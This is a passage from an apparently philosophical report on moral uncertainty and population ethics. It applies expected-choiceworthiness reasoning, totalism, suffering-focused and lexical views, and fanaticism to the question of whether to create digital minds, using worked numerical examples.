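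These are wrongs against someone who exists, and a person can object to them whatever they think about creating happy lives. A totalist might reply that if Emma's life is good on balance, it is better to create and mistreat her than not to create her. That reply is uncomfortable, because similar reasoning would excuse parents who had a child in order to exploit it, provided the child was glad to be alive.

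Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, also appeal to moral uncertainty, but they consider everything that could make an AI system's life go well or badly. In one of their examples, a software agent in a simulated town had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and invited all the other residents. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a successful party might be good for the agent. This kind of uncertainty is a reason to take the interests of AI systems seriously, but it doesn't favour creating either more or fewer such systems.

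### Is creating nobody the safe choice?

Some people go further and claim that creating nobody is morally safe. They might argue that creating nobody isn't wrong on any view, while creating minds that will suffer is wrong on some, so someone unsure which view is true shouldn't create minds at all. If this were right, we could support a policy like Metzinger's moratorium without working out how likely each view is to be true.

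The claim resembles risk-asymmetry arguments about abortion and vegetarianism. MacAskill and colleagues quote the philosopher Dan Moller, who wrote of eating meat that "all of the risks fall on the one side". They also quote Brian Weatherson, who suspected that the striking implications of such arguments might refute them, but accepted that "one rarely feels a twang of moral doubt when eating tofu curry". The argument about abortion is that even a fairly small chance that a fetus has a right to life could outweigh the considerable burdens of continuing a pregnancy and giving the child up for adoption. Lockhart thought this argument, if sound, would make much of the philosophical debate about abortion unnecessary for practical purposes.

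Danaher, in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, sets the argument out in six steps:

1. You must choose between A and B without knowing which is morally acceptable.
2. The answer depends on some moral fact X, which you don't know.
3. If X is true, A is clearly unacceptable and B is acceptable.
4. If X is false, both are acceptable and A has at most a minimal advantage.
5. You ought to minimise expected moral costs.
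6. So you ought to choose B.

Philosophers have usually used arguments like this to favour including doubtful cases in our moral concern, because wrongly excluding a being could mean treating it with great cruelty. Danaher applies the argument to artificial beings and is more sceptical. He thinks people have underestimated the harm of granting a high moral status to machines that don't deserve it. He cites a study in which Joshua Rottman and colleagues asked about 1,000 US residents to place family, strangers, parrots, rainforests and so on within a circle of moral concern. The total amount of concern was the same for everyone, and a third of them ranked animals and nature above marginalised humans. Concern for machines might therefore reduce concern for people. Danaher adds that we can avoid denying moral status to artificial beings who deserve it by not creating them. He concludes that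 the asymmetry may favour including too few artificial beings rather than too many.

Dung draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of argument. He thinks wrongly denying that a system can suffer is the worse error, because the suffering could be astronomical. Danaher acknowledges that he relies on a single study with an unrepresentative sample. A more serious problem is that a study of how people rank parrots and strangers is no evidence of how much machines might suffer, so it can't show which error is worse.

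Dung and Danaher disagree less about creation. Refraining would prevent the mistreatment that worries Dung, and Danaher recommends trying to refrain, though he doubts that we can fully control which technologies people build. Neither tries to show that refraining carries no moral risk, and the six-step argument can't show it either. Let A be creating the minds in SCREENED, B be creating nobody, and X be the claim that only suffering counts. Step 4 then requires that creating the minds has at most a minimal advantage if X is false, but on totalism the advantage is 7,200 units.

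The argument for vegetarianism had the same problem, and MacAskill and colleagues show it in a table where eating meat and eating vegetarian are each a significant wrong on at least one view. The next table applies this approach to the four options, showing how far each falls short of the best available option on each view (own arithmetic, same units as before).

| Option | Totalism | Suffering-only view | Procreative asymmetry |
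| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NONE | 7,200 | 0 | 0 |
| UNSCREENED | 1,800 | 3,800 | 1,800 |
| SCREENED | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| CAREFUL | 2,400 | 200 | 0 |

Every option falls short on at least one view, so none is safe on all of them. NONE has the largest single shortfall. Someone who ignored credences and wanted only to limit the worst possible shortfall would choose SCREENED, which never falls short by more than 1,800. Comparing the sizes of shortfalls across views assumes that the views share a scale, but the claim that every option falls short on some view doesn't.

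Leaving totalism out wouldn't make NONE the safe choice for most developers either. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if there is no moral reason against eating meat, avoiding it is the worse choice all things considered, because one enjoys eating it. Likewise, the simple form of the asymmetry ranks SCREENED and NONE equally when only the minds themselves are considered. Any other benefit of building them, such as profit or scientific knowledge, would then make building them the better choice.

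A defender of refraining could say that failing to create happiness is only an omission, and therefore much less serious than causing suffering. This might greatly reduce the 7,200 units. But MacAskill and colleagues argue that nobody should be certain that omissions matter less than actions, so some of the risk would remain. People who put suffering first have a particular reason to be wary of this defence. Vinding observes that few of us would accept a hundred dollars in exchange for someone being tortured for an hour, yet we readily decline to give up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture. The outcomes are practically the same, and he attributes the difference in our reactions largely to a bias in favour of omissions. If he is right, we can't excuse forgone happiness just because it is an omission. He can still say that happiness matters much less than suffering, but then refraining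 is safe only if his moral view is correct.

Even the stronger case against creating minds with bad lives depends on judging which lives are bad. MacAskill and colleagues allow that it isn't wholly unreasonable to think even factory-farmed chickens have lives worth living. We have far less experience judging the lives of AI systems. Waiting to create minds differs from never creating them, since minds we don't create now might still exist later.

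### Should a view that ignores happiness lower its price?

A totalist may still feel that the extra weight on suffering is unfair. The suffering-only view gives happiness no value, so its supporters have no particular insight into how much happiness is worth. Why should giving their view some credence make someone who mostly believes in totalism count happiness for less relative to suffering?

The view that happiness is worth nothing is itself a claim about what happiness is worth. Suppose a painting has a 40% chance of being a worthless forgery. A buyer should offer less for it than for one that is certainly genuine, even though the risk of forgery doesn't change what the painting would be worth if genuine. Similarly, happiness that may have no moral value should count for less than happiness that certainly has value, while the accompanying suffering should count in full because both views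 treat suffering as bad.

A view that placed great value on happiness would increase the weight of happiness in the same way. Suppose someone has 50% credence in the suffering-only view and 50% in a view on which happiness counts double. The expected value of an option is then half of 2H − S plus half of −S, which is H − S, the same as on totalism. If the second view counted happiness tenfold, 10% credence in it would cancel 90% credence in the suffering-only view (own arithmetic). So MEC isn't biased against happiness. Suffering gets extra weight because many people find it credible that suffering matters more than happiness, and hardly anyone finds the reverse credible.

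The argument from agreement can even favour creating minds. MacAskill and colleagues note that on some theories of wellbeing, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty make a life better in themselves. Other theories give these things no value of their own, but none counts them as bad. Someone unsure which theory is right should therefore give them some positive weight. Suppose that, if totalism is right about creating minds, there is a 30% chance that such goods add the equivalent of 10 units to each life in SCREENED. They would then add 3 units per mind on average, and SCREENED would beat NONE whenever credence in totalism was above about 15%, instead of 20% (own arithmetic).

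The totalist has a better case against the size of the extra weight on suffering. If every view a person finds credible gives suffering at least as much weight as happiness, the average of those views will too, whatever scale we use to compare them. But the scale does affect how much extra weight suffering gets. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar problem with animals. Someone who comes to believe that animal and human welfare matter equally might conclude either that animals matter far more than most people think or that humans matter far less.

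A suffering-weighted view with a multiple of 5 raises the same question. It could mean that suffering is five times as bad as totalists believe, or that happiness is only a fifth as good. For someone split evenly between this view and totalism, the first reading gives an average of H − 3S, and MEC recommends CAREFUL. The second gives 0.6H − S, a multiple of only about 1.7, and MEC recommends SCREENED (own arithmetic). MacAskill and colleagues treat such readings as separate theories and allow a person to have some credence in each. So someone who has decided how likely the suffering-weighted view is must still divide that credence between the two readings before applying MEC.

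## The objection that extreme views take over

Under MEC, a view that someone thinks very unlikely can still determine what they should do if far more is at stake on that view than on its rivals. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering. Agreement among moral views explains why suffering should get some extra weight. Someone who is 99% sure of totalism would expect that extra weight to be small, but under MEC it can be enormous.

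### Infinite stakes

The obvious way to include a lexical view in an average is to assign a value of minus infinity to suffering that no happiness can outweigh. Suppose someone has 0.01% credence in a lexical view that draws the line at 10 units of lifetime suffering, and the rest in totalism. UNSCREENED contains 100 minds past that line, so its expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity. SCREENED contains none if the screening works, but even a one-in-a-trillion chance of letting such a mind through makes its expected choiceworthiness minus infinity too. The same is true of CAREFUL if a fault could ever push one of its minds past the line. NONE therefore ranks highest, and still would if the credence were a million times smaller.

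MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same problem with a case about lying. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain that he should, but he has 1% credence in an absolutist view that lying is never permissible. If that view makes the lie infinitely wrong, then under MEC he should let the ten people die.

A real Doug would face a worse problem, because he would also have some credence in a view on which failing to save those people is absolutely wrong. Every option would then have some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its average would be undefined. The same is true of creating minds if a developer has even a tiny credence that some bliss is too good for any suffering to outweigh. MEC would then give the developer no guidance at all, instead of forbidding the creation of those minds.

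The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that rational people should have at most an infinitesimal credence in such views. MacAskill and colleagues object that zero credence in a view means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, yet we should surely reconsider if all our intellectual peers accepted the view after long reflection. They think even an infinitesimal credence is overconfident, because Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, were absolutists.

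Someone who holds a lexical view may not accept the minus infinity. Knutsson (2016), replying to an essay by Toby Ord, points out that they can hold that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things without saying it is infinitely worse. He also describes a version in which the total value of happiness has a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 million units, happiness can make up for suffering worth −500,000 but never for suffering worth −2 million. A view like this has little influence at low credence. With 1% credence in a version whose ceiling is 1,000 units and 99% in totalism, SCREENED scores 7,120, compared with 7,200 on totalism alone (own arithmetic).

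### Finite weights are enough

Getting rid of infinities doesn't get rid of overpowering, as Greaves and Ord stress. Suppose someone has 99% credence in totalism and 1% in a view that weighs suffering 10,000 times as heavily, and that the two views agree on the value of happiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is then

0.99(H − S) + 0.01(H − 10,000S) = H − 100.99S.

Creating minds is better than NONE only if H/S is greater than about 101. CAREFUL has a ratio of 25, so MEC rejects it, with a score of about −15,200. To pass, each mind in CAREFUL could have no more than about 0.1 units of suffering alongside its 10 units of happiness, a quarter of what it has now. A credence of just 0.24% in the extreme view would be enough to make NONE better than CAREFUL, and 0.04% would be enough for SCREENED. (These figures are own arithmetic, and they depend on the scale: if the two views agreed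 on the value of suffering instead, the required ratio would be about 1.01.)

This is the strongest form of the complaint that suffering gets too much influence. The person is 99% sure that CAREFUL would be worth 4,800 units, and under MEC they should give that up. A view also gains influence by being extreme, so a multiple of a million would have the same effect at a hundredth of the credence.

Whether extreme views take over therefore depends on how quickly credence falls as the multiple rises. Suppose someone gives 1% credence to a multiple of 100, 0.1% to 1,000, 0.01% to 10,000, and so on. Each view adds 1 to the average multiple, so the average grows without limit as we include more views. If credence fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the views would add only about 1.1 in total (own arithmetic again). Few people could say which pattern fits their own beliefs.

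### Can we dismiss these views?

A totalist might reply that credence in such views should be too low to matter in practice. That is hard to maintain about lexical views, because there is a serious argument for one of them. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives lexical threshold negative utilitarianism from principles that most people would find plausible. On this view, some tortured lives are so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it.

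Three of his principles concern the structure of "at least as good as". It is complete, so we can compare any two populations. It is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It is also separable, so people whom a change doesn't affect make no difference to whether the change is an improvement. He then adds two principles about bad lives:

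- Some population of tortured lives is worse than any population, however large, of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the result worse than adding nobody, even if the bad lives are only barely bad.

The proof first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. Suppose instead that it were at least as good as some number of them, say 1,000. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as 2,000 barely bad ones, three at least as good as 3,000, and so on, which would eventually contradict the first principle about bad lives. By the second principle, adding any number of good lives together with enough barely bad lives makes things worse. A single tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives, so adding the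 good lives together with the tortured life instead would be worse still.

Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion. Its greatest cost, he thinks, is that it appears to make extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. He examines each way out:

- **Give up transitivity or separability.** He can't take the first idea seriously. Without separability, whether to have a child could depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived.
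- **Give up completeness.** This is more plausible, but a weaker conclusion survives, on which some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. That number might be ten billion, which is tiny next to the 10²⁸ people that one estimate predicts for the future.
- **Accept that enough barely bad lives are worse than any number of tortured ones.** Totalists already accept this. Many people find it repugnant, but Mogensen suggests that his argument is a reason to go easier on totalism.
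- **Hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones.** This blocks the proof, but a developer could then justify making countless slightly miserable minds by adding some superb ones.

Magnus Vinding disputes the objection about extinction in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. The view compares tortured lives only with good lives, so someone who holds it can still oppose extinction because they think killing and frustrated preferences are very bad. They might also oppose it because they expect humanity to abolish suffering. And it isn't obvious that extinction would be bad if it happened because everyone chose not to have children.

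Vinding also thinks Mogensen tests the view on too mild a case. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in a filthy cellar. Mogensen suspects that we recoil because mistreating the child is wrong. When he imagines that the child lives far away and that the city would have to be destroyed to help her, he no longer feels that her suffering must end. Vinding replies that suffering can be much worse than hers, and that destroying a city appeals to our attachment to what already exists. He would rather start from a world with nobody in it and ask whether to create everyone, which is the developer's situation.

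### Recent work on lexical views

More recent work makes lexical views look weaker, but not negligible. Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (another name for lexical views), makes the objection about a series of slightly different pains more precise. The series runs from a long life of agony to one second of barely noticeable discomfort, and each life differs from the next by half a second or a slight change in intensity. If no number of the mildest lives can be worse than enough of the most hellish ones, then the series must contain two neighbouring kinds of life where no number of the milder kind is worse than even one of the other. Baker finds this incredible, because ten billion lives that are terrible but not quite hellish would surely be worse than a single hellish one.

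Knutsson answers arguments like this by saying that the boundary can be vague, just as some people are bald and others aren't, even though no single hair makes the difference. *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* also argues that views without any lexical boundary face a similar dilemma. Lexical views were attractive partly because they escaped some well-known impossibility theorems, but *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* reworks those theorems for choices with uncertain results, and lexical views don't escape the new versions.

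Baker used to think lexical views were the best available. Knutsson lists several philosophers who held various suffering-focused views, including Ingemar Hedenius, who thought there were some evils that no good could counterbalance. Knutsson also quotes Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, a co-author of *Moral Uncertainty*, describing themselves in 1995 as members of "the negative utilitarian family". A credence of one in a billion is unreasonably low for a view with this sort of support.

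However, Mogensen's argument supports giving enormous weight only to extreme suffering. It gives no reason to multiply the 0.4 units of suffering in a CAREFUL mind by 10,000, which produced the figure of 101. A more credible view might apply the multiple only to minds with more than 10 units of suffering. With 1% credence in that view and 99% in totalism, CAREFUL scores 4,800 if nothing goes wrong. If two of its 500 minds turned out like the badly-off ones in UNSCREENED, it would score about 750 and still beat NONE. With three such minds, it would score about −1,280 (own arithmetic). MEC then ranks CAREFUL above NONE only if the failure rate is less than about half a percent, which seems a reasonable requirement for someone creating minds that might be tortured.

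### What the remedies cost

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical when tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate its recommendations. MacAskill and colleagues' main response is that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty. For example, nobody should have zero credence in an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and even a tiny credence could dominate the decision whether to go to church. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, though they admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) argues that this response is open to serious doubt.

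One possible solution is to bound the stakes on each view. Suppose no option can score below −100,000 on any view. With 1% credence in the view that multiplies all suffering by 10,000, that view can then lower an option's average by at most 1,000 units. CAREFUL would score 3,752 and beat NONE, but UNSCREENED would score 4,346 and beat CAREFUL (own arithmetic). Both options hit the bound on the extreme view, so the extra suffering in UNSCREENED no longer counts on that view. MacAskill and colleagues warn of such strange recommendations near a bound, and add that bounds make the value of a decision depend oddly on facts about the past.

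Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, this protects us from Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and claims to have secret powers that can repay you with any finite reward you name. However unlikely his story is, a big enough reward makes handing over the wallet the better bet. But a cutoff wouldn't help with a 1% credence in an extreme view unless it were absurdly high. The result would also depend on how finely we divided moral views, since someone could split a 1% credence among a million slight variants, each below the cutoff.

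Both solutions face a more general obstacle. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Timid theories permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Anyone who avoids both must give up transitivity, an option Mogensen couldn't take seriously. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, concludes that we should accept fanaticism, because denying it would make us absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in the odds. Most of these examples involve gains, but Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism so that it also covers tiny chances of extreme disaster.

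MacAskill and colleagues also suggest treating absolutist theories as rankings, with no fact about how much better one option is than another. Under their Borda rule, an option earns points on each view according to how many options rank below it, and we weight the points by credence. Suppose a very strict lexical view ranks NONE first, then CAREFUL, SCREENED and UNSCREENED. If the rest of a person's credence is in totalism, NONE wins only when credence in the lexical view is above 60% (own arithmetic). This prevents a takeover but discards information, because the lexical view would have the same influence whether one mind or a million faced torture, as long as the ranking stayed the same.

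MacAskill and colleagues' last suggestion is to allow for another way of comparing the views, in which totalism and the lexical view agree about how much the worst suffering matters. Happiness then matters almost nothing by comparison on the lexical view, while on this version of totalism it matters as much as torture. They find this comparison less natural but would give it some credence. If someone had 1% credence in the lexical view with its line at 10 units, a credence of about 0.4% in this version of totalism would be enough for UNSCREENED to beat NONE (own arithmetic). A small credence would still decide the result, though the result may sound more sensible.

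Other remedies limit each view's influence directly. Statistical normalization rescales the views so that their values are equally spread out before we average them, while a moral parliament gives each view delegates who bargain over the decision. Baker argues that statistical normalization does not solve fanaticism.

### Insurance or Pascal's mugging?

When a low-credence view outweighs the others, Greaves and Ord think the right reaction depends on the case. Insuring a house is sensible even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%, but handing a wallet to Pascal's mugger is not. To judge which of these a case resembles, they look at how low the credence is and how repugnant the resulting recommendation would be. Their example of a bad case is a view on which setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good. Credence in that view should be well under 0.0001%, and its recommendation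 is horrible. By contrast, they think an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in totalism or a critical-level view, given the state of the debate.

The table applies this to views that give extra weight to suffering, with the remaining credence in totalism (own arithmetic).

| Credence in the extreme view | Weight on suffering | Happiness needed per unit of suffering |
| --- | --- | --- |
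| 1% | 10,000 | about 101 |
| One in a billion | 10,000 | 1.00001 |
| One in a billion | 100 billion | about 101 |

People buy insurance against risks they give a credence of around 1%, and most people don't find it repugnant to choose not to create minds, so the 1% case passes both parts of the test. At a credence of one in a billion, a weight of 10,000 makes no practical difference. The view takes over only if we raise the weight to about 100 billion, which is like the mugger raising his offer until it works. Adding a rule to MEC to ignore such cases would be a small change, and the 1% case would still count.

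The comparison with insurance is imperfect, because homeowners pay a small premium and keep the house, while someone who chooses NONE over CAREFUL gives up everything at stake according to totalism. Spending more to ensure that no mind in CAREFUL suffers badly would be much more like insurance. It is also doubtful that a weight of 10,000 on every kind of suffering deserves 1% credence. Greaves and Ord defend a minimum credence for totalism partly because a sizeable minority of specialists accept it, but no comparable group defends a weight of 10,000.

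Even so, Greaves and Ord allow that someone could reasonably treat their less extreme cases of overpowering as a reason to reject MEC. That would be a reason to reject it on every subject, since views about lying, cats or happiness can take over in the same way. Suppose someone had 1% credence in a view that multiplied happiness by 10,000, 1% in the view that multiplied suffering by 10,000, and the rest in totalism. The two extreme views would cancel out exactly, and MEC would rank the options as totalism does (own arithmetic).

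Suffering is a special case because the opposite extreme is much harder to believe. In a paper on lexical views, Baker finds it plausible at first sight that enough hellish lives would make a population bad however many heavenly lives it also contained, though Baker goes on to reject the view behind this. But Baker treats the reverse claim, that enough heavenly lives would make a population good however many hellish lives it contained, as a refutation of any view that implies it.

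## The objection that totalism takes over

People who doubt totalism can make the opposite complaint about MEC. In all three scenarios that Greaves and Ord analyse in detail, totalism or a close relative of it takes over. If this happened with AI minds, a developer with even a very small credence in totalism would have to create as many happy minds as possible, whatever else they believed.

### Limited and unlimited stakes

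Greaves and Ord weigh totalism against several rivals. The Average View holds that the value of an outcome is the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. On variable value views, extra happy lives make the world better, but each adds less than the one before, and the total they can add is limited. Presentism counts only people who exist now or existed in the past. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose.

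On all of these views, extra people can make only a limited difference. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) gives an example with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. We could either raise everyone to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. Creating new people can never raise the average above 1.5, so the Average View always favours the first option. Totalism favours the second once there are more than about 6.7 billion new people, and the margin grows with each additional person.

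Suppose someone has 1% credence in totalism and 99% in the Average View, and that raising everyone from 1 to 2 matters equally on both views. On the Average View, the case against creating new people never exceeds 10 billion units, and it falls towards 5 billion as their number rises. On totalism, the gain from creating them grows without limit. At about 350 billion new people, 1% of that gain outweighs 99% of the case against, so under MEC we should create them (own arithmetic).

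Greaves and Ord's result holds for any credence in totalism above zero, because a lower credence, or a different exchange rate between the two views, would only change the number of people required. They add that a plan to create more people can rank above the alternatives even if it will probably fail, because a large enough population makes up for a small chance of success.

### Extinction and colonisation

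This result concerns populations that grow without limit, so Greaves and Ord also check whether realistic populations are large enough. They compare totalism with a view that counts only present people, and assume both views put the same value on a change in a present person's welfare.

In their extinction case, the present generation gives up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity survives, the expected future population is seven billion people per century for a million years, or 10,000 generations the size of the present one. A one-in-100,000 chance of saving them all is worth a tenth of a generation's welfare, which is 100 times the sacrifice. After subtracting the present generation's loss, totalism favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the other view opposes it. The sacrifice is therefore better in expectation if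 credence in totalism is more than about 1% of credence in the other view.

Colonising other planets raises the stakes much further. Greaves and Ord imagine settlements on 100,000 planets, each lasting 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To start the settlements, people on Earth give up 10% of their quality of life for a century. The stakes under totalism are then 100 million times larger than under the other view, so a credence in totalism of about one in 100 million is enough for it to decide the choice. Even ten settlements lasting 1,000 years would make the stakes about 50 times larger (own arithmetic).

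These figures depend on how we compare the views. Greaves and Ord find that if we rescale the views to give each equal influence, it becomes much harder for totalism to overpower the others, and this happens only on some versions of the method.

### Merging critical levels

Critical-level views subtract a fixed level from each person's welfare before adding up the results. Totalism is the critical-level view that sets this level at zero. All of these views count every extra life in full, so their stakes are unlimited too. Credences in different critical levels combine into a single level, so the view that takes over in large populations is, strictly speaking, a critical-level view with that combined level. In an example from Greaves and Ord, 40% credence in totalism and 10% in a critical level of α have the same effect as 50% credence in a level of α/5.

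Suppose α is 20, which is higher than the welfare of any mind in our four options. Someone certain of that level would reject every option except NONE. But the merged level is only 4, which is below the welfare of 8 that the minds in SCREENED have. If the other 50% of credence is in the suffering-only view, SCREENED scores 900 and CAREFUL scores 1,300 (own arithmetic). With the critical level at zero, SCREENED would come first.

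Greaves and Ord accept that critical levels could reverse their conclusions. If the extra lives were mediocre, or if someone had a lot of credence in a very high critical level, the case against a large population would outweigh the case for one.

The Average View may also conflict with totalism less often than it seems to. Tarsney and Thomas show that when our choice leaves enough people or animals unaffected, the Average View ranks options like a critical-level view whose critical level is the average welfare of this background population. They argue that the real background population, which may include past humans and animals, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present human population. If its average welfare were 1, adding the minds in SCREENED would raise the average, and the two views would agree about creating them.

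### Views on which suffering adds up

Greaves and Ord don't include the suffering-only view in their list of rivals. They say the list includes every theory they know of that someone has advocated, is precise enough, and fits their assumptions. The suffering-only view seems to qualify, since it gives every outcome a definite value.

They explain that a view can escape overpowering only if its case against the larger population grows without limit as that population grows. Their example is a Reverse Total View, which gives every outcome the negative of its value under totalism. They call this view completely implausible, and they doubt that any serious view meets the condition, though critical-level views are a partial exception.

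The suffering-only view meets it whenever the extra lives contain suffering. Greaves and Ord don't discuss this case, so the rest of this argument extends their result, using this report's own arithmetic. Suppose a developer makes n copies of an option with happiness H and suffering S. With credence p in totalism and the rest in the suffering-only view, one copy scores pH − S, as before, so n copies score n(pH − S).

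Any number of copies, even a trillion, is worth creating if and only if one copy is. Creating more copies only raises the stakes of the decision.

The result is very different if the rest of the credence is in presentism. Suppose the project would reduce the welfare of people who already exist by 72,000 units, however many copies the developer makes. That loss is all that matters on presentism, and it becomes negligible next to the stakes on totalism as n grows. At 1% credence in totalism, each copy of SCREENED adds 72 units to the expected score, so the project is worthwhile with more than 1,000 copies. At a credence of one in a billion, it is worthwhile with more than 10 billion copies.

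If someone has 98% credence in presentism and splits the other 2% between totalism and the suffering-only view, both latter views overpower presentism when n is large. The decision then depends on how the 2% is split, as it did when most of the credence was in the asymmetry. Enough copies of SCREENED will beat NONE if more than a fifth of the 2% is in totalism.

The extinction and colonisation cases look different too. Suppose future lives contain five units of happiness for every unit of suffering, as SCREENED did. When the only rival is the suffering-only view, totalism needs a credence of about 20% to prevail in either case, although far more people are at stake in the colonisation case.

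Scale can even strengthen the case against creating minds. Knutsson's version of a lexical view puts a ceiling on the total value of happiness. If the ceiling is 1 million units, one copy of SCREENED is worth 7,200, as it is under totalism. But a thousand copies contain 9 million units of happiness, of which only 1 million count, and 1.8 million of suffering, so they score −800,000. Once happiness has reached the ceiling, each further copy only lowers the total, as it would on the suffering-only view.

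The stakes under the procreative asymmetry are also unlimited whenever some of the minds fare badly, whereas presentism would ignore those minds along with the happy ones. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, some asymmetric views require us to keep the total welfare of the future above zero, so they may even support creating happy minds to offset miserable ones. If the 100 badly-off minds in UNSCREENED were going to exist anyway, such a view would favour adding 225 minds like those in SCREENED to bring the total up to zero (own arithmetic), but it would give no reason to add many more.

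Greaves and Ord admit that MEC leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the lives in the larger population are barely above the merged critical level. Credence in the suffering-only view also softens this result. A life can be barely worth living because it contains almost nothing, or because it contains great happiness and almost as much suffering. At p = 0.5, a mind with 0.1 units of happiness and no suffering adds a little to the score, so enough of them could outweigh any population of flourishing people. A mind with 10 units of happiness and 9.9 of suffering scores −4.9, so creating more of them lowers the total (own arithmetic).

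### How many minds there could be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities estimates the future number of digital minds by adding up their possible uses, such as virtual friends and office workers. The median estimate is about 4.8 million in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The mean estimate for 2050 is 12.1 billion, and the high estimate is 91 billion. Shiller counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence, but these systems might not be sentient.

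The mean matters more than the median because MEC averages over everything that might happen. The mean is nine times the median because of unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of AI researchers, AI employees and "simulants" (minds that live in simulated worlds). Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week and a simulant to run continuously, so if both were sentient, one simulant would have as many hours of experience as 28 virtual friends (own arithmetic). The expected balance of happiness and suffering could therefore depend mostly on kinds of minds that will probably never be common.

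*Futures with Digital Minds* asked experts how quickly digital minds would multiply, assuming that the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median answers were five years to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans and ten years to match that of a trillion. Some expected growth to take centuries. The sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

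Over the long run the numbers could be far larger. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates about 10¹⁸ digital lives if civilisation stays on Earth and 10⁴⁵ if it spreads across the Milky Way. The Earth figure assumes that a digital mind uses roughly as much power as a human brain and that 1% of the planet's sunlight is available to run such minds.

The table applies some of these numbers to minds like the ones in SCREENED. The calculations use 10% credence in totalism, 90% in a single rival, and a fixed harm of 1 million units of suffering to people who already exist (own arithmetic).

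| Number of minds | Score if the rival is presentism | Score if the rival is the suffering-only view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | −999,280 | −1,000,900 |
| 1.34 billion | 1.07 billion | −1.34 billion |
| 12.1 billion | 9.7 billion | −12.1 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁷ | −10¹⁸ |

At Shiller's median for 2050, totalism already outweighs presentism. It doesn't outweigh the suffering-only view at any scale, because SCREENED has 5 units of happiness per unit of suffering, and someone with 10% credence in totalism needs more than 10.

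### When totalism does take over

Totalism can still outweigh the suffering-only view if the minds are happy enough. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists several ways digital minds might get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Many of these advantages would multiply both happiness and suffering, which has the same effect as a larger n. For example, digital minds would be easy to copy and cheap to run, and they might think thousands or even millions of times faster than we do.

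Other possibilities would raise the ratio of happiness to suffering. Boredom and tolerance weaken human pleasures, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could remove both, along with much of the pain. They also give an evolutionary reason to think that our worst pains are more intense than our best pleasures. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Designers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, so they might be able to make pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

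At 1,000 units of happiness per unit of suffering, totalism would need a credence of only 0.1% to prevail. If the minds didn't suffer at all, any credence above zero would be enough, because the suffering-only view would give no reason against creating them. Under MEC, someone almost certain that happiness doesn't matter should then create as many of these minds as possible, even if this did some harm to people who already exist. Critics of totalism fear this kind of takeover, but supporters of either view can't consistently object to one view overpowering the other only when their own view loses.

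However, a ratio that high would require minds that almost never malfunction. Suppose each mind has a 999-in-1,000 chance of getting 1,000 units of happiness and a one-in-1,000 chance of malfunctioning and getting 1,000 units of suffering instead. The expected ratio is 999, even though the minds that work properly never suffer. Shulman and Bostrom note that misery, like bliss, might far exceed anything humans can experience. If the malfunction caused a million units of suffering, the ratio would fall just below 1, and even a totalist should refuse to create the minds (own arithmetic).

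Such extreme minds may also be far in the future. Most experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* doubted that minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within a decade of the first digital mind. There could therefore be billions of minds with fairly ordinary ratios of happiness to suffering, and MEC's recommendation would depend on how we divide our credence between totalism and the suffering-only view.

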